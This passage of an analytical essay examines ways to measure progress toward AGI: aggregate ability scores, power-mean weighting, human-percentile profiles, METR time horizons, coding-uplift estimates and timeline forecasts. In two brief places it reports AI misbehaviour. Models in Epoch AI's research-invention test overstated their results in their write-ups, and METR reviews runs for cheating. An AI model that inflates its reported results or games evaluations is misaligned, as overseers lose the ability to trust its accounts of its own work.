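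When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI nevertheless declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. Optimists can also change the criteria after the fact, by treating a test as proof of more than its designers intended.

A new test is fair if critics can explain how a system could have passed the old one without having the ability, or if they warned of this beforehand. The old result should keep whatever value it had. Models learned to resolve most pronouns in the schemas, and someone who wanted only that had no reason to keep looking for a solution. Boutilier's question is a good safeguard for future tests. Designers of a benchmark for continual learning or planning could publish, before any model has taken it, what they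 would conclude from a pass.

### Has anyone solved a component?

Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on six basic problems, which is one form of the more general claim that nobody has solved any component of AGI. Whether a component counts as solved depends on the component and on the criterion.

| Criterion | Common sense | Solving novel problems | Proving theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
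| Named benchmark | Met in 2019 | Met on all three ARC-AGI versions | Met |
| Fresh tests | Partly met | Met for unfamiliar games | Met by proofs of open problems |
| Human reliability | Not met | Met for these games, with the companies' software | Met with a proof checker |
| Use in a larger system | Partly met, with people checking | Met for these games | Met |
| Explanation of the method | Not met | Not met | Not met |

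If passing a named benchmark counts as solving a subproblem, the claim that none has been solved is plainly false, but the Winograd schemas show that passing a benchmark can mean very little. Fresh tests are a better standard. The claim is false by that standard too, because models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

Critics have their strongest case on reliability. AI has met this criterion where a computer can check the answer or where the rules are fixed, as in proofs and games. In open-ended work, somebody must still look for mistakes, and nobody has shown that models fail as rarely or as harmlessly as people do. Similarly, AI succeeds most easily inside a larger system when another part of the system can catch its errors.

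The claim is true of all three abilities if a solution must explain why the method works. An explanation helps predict failures, but we shouldn't require one to call a problem solved, since evolution produced intelligence without one.

Theorem proving therefore meets four of the five criteria, and it is a large part of an ability on the lists by Hendrycks et al. and by Cremer and Whittlestone. Bouchard's six problems do not include it. Someone who defends that list can accept every proof of 2026 and still say that continual learning and reliability in open-ended work are unsolved. It is much harder to say that everything on the longer lists is unsolved.

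## Combining partial results into one measure of progress

A single total lets people compare models and track progress from year to year, even when some items on a list are nearly finished and others have hardly begun. But whoever calculates it must decide how much each item counts and whether a strong result in one area can make up for a weak one elsewhere. For GPT-5, different decisions produce totals from 0% to 58% from nearly the same test results.

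### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues call the sum of their ten scores the AGI score. They divide the ten points for each ability among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
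| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Inferring rules, adapting to unstated ones |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly hallucinations |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All four skills, especially visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm, music, natural speech |
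| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and sums |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the score through task descriptions and examples rather than a dataset or program, and anyone can grade a model by hand. For example, a grader can test lasting memory by asking the model to name a person it met yesterday, or test planning by asking for a 14-day trip through three cities with few direct flights. Graders may use existing benchmarks, but a high score on one does not automatically earn the points. They should also reword the questions to catch models that have trained on the tests.

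Each subproblem can raise the total score only by the points assigned to it. Planning, which Bouchard considers one of six basic unsolved problems, is worth one point, while continual learning is worth ten. GPT-5 already has the planning point, so a later model that could plan a year's work for a whole company would score no higher on planning.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights have only a moderate effect on the total. GPT-5's total would rise to 60% if speed were left out, or to 61% if the two kinds of long-term memory were counted as a single ability. It would fall to 52% if memory storage counted double.

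They worry more about adding the scores together, and warn that the total "could be misleading". For example, a system with full marks in nine areas and zero for memory storage would score 90% overall, yet its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

### Scores for later models

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, took its scores for a leading model from their original table. Todd did not grade GPT-5.4, but he guessed that, running as an agent, it would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, without reaching 100%.

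The closest thing to a grading of GPT-6 Astra is a review by the AGI Society, described in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* It concluded that the published evidence did not yet show Astra to be an AGI. The review separated direct tests of Astra from estimates and from results for earlier systems, and it found no comparable tests for some abilities. A total score would have to assign those abilities a number, and a zero would wrongly treat a missing test as a failure.

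Anyone grading a current agent would also have to decide what counts as memory. An agent that keeps notes could look up the name of the person it met yesterday, which would seem to earn the points. But Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a missing ability. Two careful graders could therefore differ by as much as ten points on the same agent.

Commercial indexes are more up to date, but they measure something else. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tying Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks, so the 73 doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 had moved 16 points closer to AGI than GPT-5. The tie doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same strengths.

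### How far strengths can offset weaknesses

Compensability is the degree to which a combined score lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. An ordinary average is fully compensable, since ten points lost in one ability and gained in another leave it unchanged. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. He proposes the power mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

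Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities and sᵢ is the score for ability *i*. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and when *p* is a very large negative number, it gives almost exactly the lowest score.

Lower values of *p* penalize unevenness more. Suppose one system scores 50 on both of two abilities, and another scores 90 and 10. Both average 50. At lower values of *p*, the even system still scores 50, but the uneven one falls to 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1.

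Fourati applied the formula to an earlier version of the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. To avoid choosing a single exponent, he also averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

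Fourati thinks the last column describes the models best. He points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to its 24% in that column than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on another hard reasoning test, close to its 7% in the same column.

These matches are weak evidence because they didn't last long. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, while continual learning was still unsolved. On Fourati's measure, a model with full marks for nine abilities but zero for memory storage would reach only about 38%. Models can improve on a puzzle benchmark without lasting memory, so their scores on it can't confirm a measure that depends so heavily on memory.

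### The priorities that follow from the formula

The exponent also determines which ability a laboratory should improve first. To see why, take the derivative of Mₚ with respect to one score, which gives the value of a small gain in that ability. Differentiating the outer power gives a factor of 1/p, and differentiating sᵢᵖ gives a factor of p, so the two cancel. What remains is:

value of a small gain in ability i = (1/n) (sᵢ/Mₚ)^(p−1)

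At *p* = 1 the exponent is zero, so a one-point gain counts the same in every ability. At lower values of *p*, it counts more where the score is low. The table compares the effect of a one-point gain at three scores, with the effect at 90 set to 1.

| Current score | Value at p = 1 | Value at p = 0 | Value at p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

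GPT-5 scored 60% for hearing and 30% for speed. Suppose a team could spend a year raising hearing by six points or speed by two. At *p* = 1, the hearing gain would raise the combined score three times as much as the speed gain. At *p* = 0, it would raise the score about 1.5 times as much. At *p* = −1, the speed gain would raise the score about a third more than the hearing gain. The model and the research options are the same in each case, so the disagreement over priorities comes entirely from the formula.

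The right exponent depends partly on how real tasks use the abilities. If every task required just one ability, and all ten were needed equally often, the ordinary average would be the share of tasks the system could do. If every task required all ten, and failures were independent, the success rate would be the product of the scores, as with the insurance clerk. The geometric mean (*p* = 0) ranks systems in the same order as that product, so it would be the natural choice. GPT-5 was useful despite scoring zero for memory storage, so not every task can require all ten abilities.

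Fourati bases his argument for stricter rules on research on human abilities and on engineered systems, in which the weakest part can limit the whole. He does not measure how many abilities ordinary tasks combine. Without that information, a laboratory that picks an exponent is partly assuming which problems it should prioritize.

### The cost of a zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. The harmonic mean can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5's 16% at *p* = 0 depends on that choice. The table below repeats the calculation with other values for memory storage. It uses the final table of scores, which puts Fourati's own results about a point lower.

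| Score assumed for memory storage | Geometric mean | Average over p |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 15% | 23% |
| One thousandth | 31% | 28% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 54% | 54% |

Raising a memory score from one millionth to one thousandth doubles the geometric mean, though no existing test could distinguish the two scores. Raising memory from one millionth to 1% adds more to the geometric mean than raising it from 1% to 30%, although only the second change would make much difference to a user. The result also depends on the units, because Fourati's formula as printed takes scores from 0 to 100, and one millionth of a point on that scale would give about 10%. His figure of 16% is correct only if the scores are fractions between 0 and 1.

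Memory storage ranks first with any of the tiny values, but the choice of value changes how much effort it seems to deserve. At *p* = 0, a small gain in memory is worth 300,000 times as much as the same gain in speed if memory is scored at one millionth, but 300 times as much if it is scored at one thousandth. A laboratory that ranks problems by return on effort needs that ratio, but the tests don't provide it.

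Grouping the abilities differently also changes the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* leaves out sight and hearing and sorts the other eight abilities into two groups. The first group contains knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory, and the second contains reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-5 averages 66% in the first group, which includes its score of zero, and 47% in the second, so the geometric mean of the two averages is 55% rather than zero.

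Dividing the list more finely lowers the score. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, a card-sorting test with an unstated rule. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the skills within each ability, reasoning falls from 70% to 19% and hearing from 60% to about 1%. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That figure is hard to treat as a bound, because substituting a slightly larger number for zero would raise it. And on a long enough list of skills, almost any system, and probably almost any person, would score zero on at least one.

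### A profile with no total

Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026 avoids these problems by giving no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties (such as perception, learning and memory) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). They propose testing each faculty with several kinds of task, because a test's format alone may raise or lower a model's score. They also propose keeping the questions secret and having outsiders check the tasks and results.

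A large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions and tools. The model's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues would also report the uncertainty, since a model may give very different answers when asked the same question twice.

They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it stores information. An agent that remembers by taking notes would therefore usually get credit for remembering. They admit that this can spoil some tests, since a model that looks up a historical date online has not shown that it remembers the date.

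The question of compensability, or whether strengths can offset weaknesses, remains even without a total score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. A system's weakest faculty alone determines whether it meets that standard, so strengths cannot offset weaknesses. Many people would fail it too. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is realistic for people, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten.

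The percentage of people a model outperforms can also hide its progress. Suppose everyone in the sample answers between 94% and 98% of the questions on a test correctly. A model that improves from 20% to 93% still beats nobody, but a rise from there to 99% puts it ahead of everybody. A forecaster who saw only the profile, and not the raw scores, would miss most of the improvement and then be surprised by a sudden jump.

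The paper profiles three invented systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues therefore announced a public competition on the website Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in available tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and self-control) and social cognition. Lothian (2026), who entered the competition, explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that such tests are needed because existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may not mean that a model has solved anything new.

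The competition's results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. Critics attacked another winning entry as obviously AI-generated. The competition rewarded people for designing tests, so its results are weak evidence of how close any model is to AGI.

### Whether 57% of the points is 57% of the work

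Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, and it does have roughly half the points. But half the work would be done only if every point took the same effort, and their own analysis suggests that some take more. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, they expected 33 to come from ordinary research and the ten for memory storage from a breakthrough.

Suppose each point for memory storage takes five units of work and each of the other 90 points takes one. GPT-5 would then have completed 41% of the work. If a memory storage point takes twenty units, the figure is 20%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the AGI score was not designed to measure it. Fourati's 24% is no better as an estimate of work, because it doesn't account for effort either.

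The score also covers only one product, so it can miss progress made elsewhere in the field. GPT-4 got no points for hearing, although other programs had been transcribing speech for years. Part of the six-point gain that followed came from adding an existing kind of technology. Some of the hearing points GPT-5 still lacked probably reflected OpenAI's priorities more than unsolved research, since a startup already had better voice models.

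Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it can do 57% of what a typical adult can. They did not give the full set of tasks to a sample of people, so nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would score. If a graduate would score 85%, for example, GPT-5's score would be about two-thirds of that.

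### Whether human categories fit machines

The case for these ten abilities rests on a century of research on people. Psychologists gave many tests to many people and grouped the tests on which the same people tended to do well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes that independent evidence from researchers' later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI, how to set the weights and what to count as a pass. For example, the human studies provide no evidence for giving memory storage exactly ten points.

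GPT-5's scores suggest that a machine's abilities may divide differently from a person's. The human theory treats working memory as one broad ability, but GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, none with sound, and a quarter of the marks with images. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. GPT-5 therefore probably lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision, for which it also lost points under visual processing. A list of abilities based on how models fail might separate text from images and sound before it separated memory from reasoning.

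*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and asks whether applying the human theory to language models is a category error. Its starting hypothesis is that scores on human-style tests will have little connection with how well models perform. This seems too strong an objection to the AGI score. A model that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, and the tests can identify missing abilities like this even if the ten categories don't match how a model's abilities are organized.

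Researchers could check the categories by giving the full set of tests to many models. If the categories fit, tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have graded only two models, which is too few because any two tests on which the models' scores differ will correlate perfectly. Even with many models, the correlations would be harder to interpret than those from human test-takers. As Krakauer points out, AI models are not independent individuals from a natural population. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text, and aim for high scores on benchmarks they already know.

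Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities that no list of human faculties includes. Some machines can already perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. Until somebody does, we can tell from a low score for attention or metacognition that a system differs from people, but not which jobs it will fail at. They recommend testing a system intended for practical use on the job itself.

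## Measuring whole tasks instead of components

Researchers can measure how much complete work a system can do instead of measuring its separate faculties. Repairing a large program may require memory, planning and attention in unknown proportions, but researchers can still test whether the repaired program works. They can therefore track progress without agreeing on a list of subproblems or on how much each one counts.

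Whole-task measurements still need a common scale for very different tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person takes to complete each task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks saturate so quickly that each one covers only a few years, and its scores can't be compared with those on the next. Using human time let METR put GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

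### Calculating a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Work that could be divided among many people doesn't count as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks.

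METR then pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours, because 4 is the square root of 2 × 8. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

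The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results to predict the chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes the length for 80%.

Take Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its horizon as 16 hours, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours at 80% success. Two points are enough to fix the curve. For a time horizon of *h* hours and a task of *t* hours, these two give:

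chance of success = h / (h + t)

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success when *h* is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph does not address reliability. But the 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

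### Extrapolating to a month of work

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. Reaching it takes 2.6 doublings, which is about nine and a half months at the current rate. If the trend holds, public models will have a one-month time horizon by early September 2027.

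That "if" includes the assumption that 27 hours is accurate. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, the results place almost no upper limit on how good it might be. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress.

Adding longer tasks narrows the range but also changes the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The one-hour figure from 2025 and the 27-hour figure also come from different sets of tasks. A straight line between them on METR's graph would give a doubling time of 4.2 months rather than 3.6.

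The pace also has to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024 they had grown about threefold a year. The post attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing power that its share could no longer rise quickly. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

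The date depends just as much on the required success rate. If the curve keeps the shape it had for Mythos Preview, a model with a 27-hour horizon can complete tasks of only about seven hours at 80% success.

| Growth of the horizon | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| Triples every year | July 2028 | October 2029 |

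How much work a month-long task involves also depends on who does it. METR's professionals are new to each project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. According to Naam, an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes such an expert a month could then take METR's professionals ten months, and models would need another year to reach a ten-month horizon.

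The forecast also assumes that the month-long tasks resemble the current ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that the current tasks are very unlike ordinary work because they involve no cooperation or competition, rarely limit resources, and seldom punish mistakes. The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

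Checking the forecast would be expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work.

### Work that is harder to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

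METR's November tests included some work of that kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people in the tests at coding and optimization. They also found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score.

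*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor did. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

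Fable 5.2 therefore scores 82% if partial marks count and zero if only work of employee standard counts. METR's pass-or-fail scoring is closer to the second method, so if it used Epoch's tasks and standard, scores could stay at zero through years of improvement. Partial marks can overstate progress, because a report that is 82% right may save as little work as Bouchard's financial summaries did.

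By October 2026, Epoch AI had tested whether models could invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, two models tried to find one as good as a method that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. A single task can't establish a trend, but this one does show that models that succeed at long coding tasks won't necessarily succeed at research.

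The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a different measure of research, which METR tried in July 2026. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more with a smaller budget, and people would achieve more with a larger one. METR used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already highly optimized. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have appeared since, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

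*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the most detailed figures on everyday research. OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

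For a three-hour task, the formula above converts those percentages into time horizons of 54 minutes in March and 2.6 hours in October. The horizon would then have doubled every 4.6 months, a little more slowly than on METR's tasks. The October horizon is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which is not surprising because OpenAI's researchers know their own code.

Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success. After adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If the formula holds, a model with a 2.6-hour horizon should have an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, so short tasks at OpenAI fail more often than their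 length suggests. Task length probably explains less of the difficulty in real work than in METR's tests.

### Turning time horizons into dates

Forecasting a milestone from time horizons requires deciding how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecasters extrapolate METR's trend and guess what horizon such an AI needs. They convert that horizon into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimate when a leading company will have enough.

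They then make three adjustments to METR's straight line. Growth in chips, staff and investment may slow, which would delay the milestone. AI may speed up research, which would bring it forward. The horizon may also grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They expect this because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

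Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, did not know whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The table shows how much this matters if the horizon starts at 27 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months.

| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 9.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 100 working years | 46 months | 27 months |
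| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

The two kinds of growth reach one month at nearly the same date, so it is hard to tell them apart from the data so far. But the choice between them changed Kokotajlo's own forecast by five years. The model predicted an Automated Coder in 2029 with superexponential growth and in 2034 with steady doubling. With steady doubling at the faster pace of recent years, it predicted 2030.

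Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the related problem that no measure of AI has units of equal size. Extending the time horizon from one hour to two may require more or less progress than extending it from one month to two. If later doublings need less progress, the horizon will grow superexponentially even if research continues at the same pace.

The model's next milestone after coding is a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace the human researchers too. That requires research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. The forecasters estimate separately how quickly research taste will improve, so their forecast still includes a component.

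The forecasters have revised their dates several times. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, partly because the forecasters switched to METR's revised set of tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

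In the August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including doubt about whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would provide 20. Assuming that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, he estimated that it doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

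This method replaces uncertainty about the required horizon with uncertainty about the current uplift. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 on average. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would move the forecast to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

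The largest revision came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

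Revising the forecast after such a surprise was reasonable, but the surprise is also a reason to distrust the new dates. Lifland and colleagues got one of them, February 2027, by keeping only the old model's simulations that matched the new speed, which were among the most extreme it had produced. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

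### Would a missing component show up?

Kokotajlo thought continual learning and data efficiency were the most plausible weaknesses of current AI. But he doubted that AI needed either one in order to speed up research dramatically, because workarounds such as huge stores of files and the pooled experience of many agents might be enough.

The rise of the time horizon partly supports him. It went from one hour to 27 without a solution to continual learning, so checkable software tasks of that length evidently don't require one, though longer tasks may. Suppose that 5% of 27-hour tasks, 20% of one-month tasks and 60% of six-month tasks require skills that have to be learned on the job. A model that could not learn this way but was otherwise perfect would complete 95%, 80% and 40% of them. Its horizon would stop rising somewhere between one month and six, and the graph would show little sign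 of this limit beforehand. Extrapolating the trend to longer tasks therefore requires some reason to believe that they need the same abilities as shorter ones.

METR's choice of tasks makes a warning even less likely. Its tasks are self-contained, so a person who has worked somewhere for years has little advantage over a newcomer. This makes the comparison with a model fair, but it excludes work that depends on long experience with a client, such as editing Patel's videos. A model could reach a horizon of several months on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace his editors.

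Time horizons are also of limited use to a laboratory deciding what to work on. The laboratory can see that a model fails half of the 27-hour tasks, but not why. To find out, someone has to read the failed attempts and sort them by cause, which produces a new list of subproblems. The failures Hong describes would make a different list from Bouchard's. For example, Hong describes models preferring their own output to better work by people, which fits most closely under metacognition on the list by Burnell and colleagues.

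## Turning a list of subproblems into a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how long each subproblem will take and on whether researchers must solve the subproblems in order, can work on them all at once, or might find one advance that solves them all. Which of these three a forecaster assumes can change the date more than the time estimates for individual subproblems do.

### Six problems on three schedules

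Suppose a list has six problems, and the chance of solving each one is the same every year, however long researchers have already worked on it. The time to solve each problem then follows an exponential distribution. If the average is ten years, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after *t* years is e^(−t/10). After ten years that is 37%, so each problem has a 63% chance of being solved by then.

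If one advance solves all six problems, the list is equivalent to a single problem that takes ten years on average and has a 63% chance of being solved within ten.

If researchers have to solve the problems one after another, the average times add up to 60 years. To finish within ten years, they need six solutions when the average for that period is one. The number of solutions in ten years follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of five or fewer is e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120), or 99.94%, which leaves a 0.06% chance of finishing.

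If six teams work simultaneously and independently, the work is done when the slowest team finishes. The first solution takes 10/6 years on average, because any of the six teams may provide it. The next takes another 10/5 years, then 10/4, and so on, for a total of 10 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 24.5 years. Each team has a 0.632 chance of finishing within ten years, so the chance that all six do is 0.632⁶, or about 6%.

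| Schedule | Average time | Chance of finishing within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 60 years | 0.06% |
| In parallel, independently | 24.5 years | 6% |
| One advance solves all | 10 years | 63% |

The parallel schedule is faster only because it has six teams. If a single team splits its time equally among the unsolved problems, and its chance of solving each is proportional to the time it spends on that problem, it still averages one solution every ten years and needs 60 years in total.

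A forecaster who considers the three schedules equally likely would put the chance of finishing within ten years at 23%. About nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that one advance solves everything, so the forecast depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks that is.

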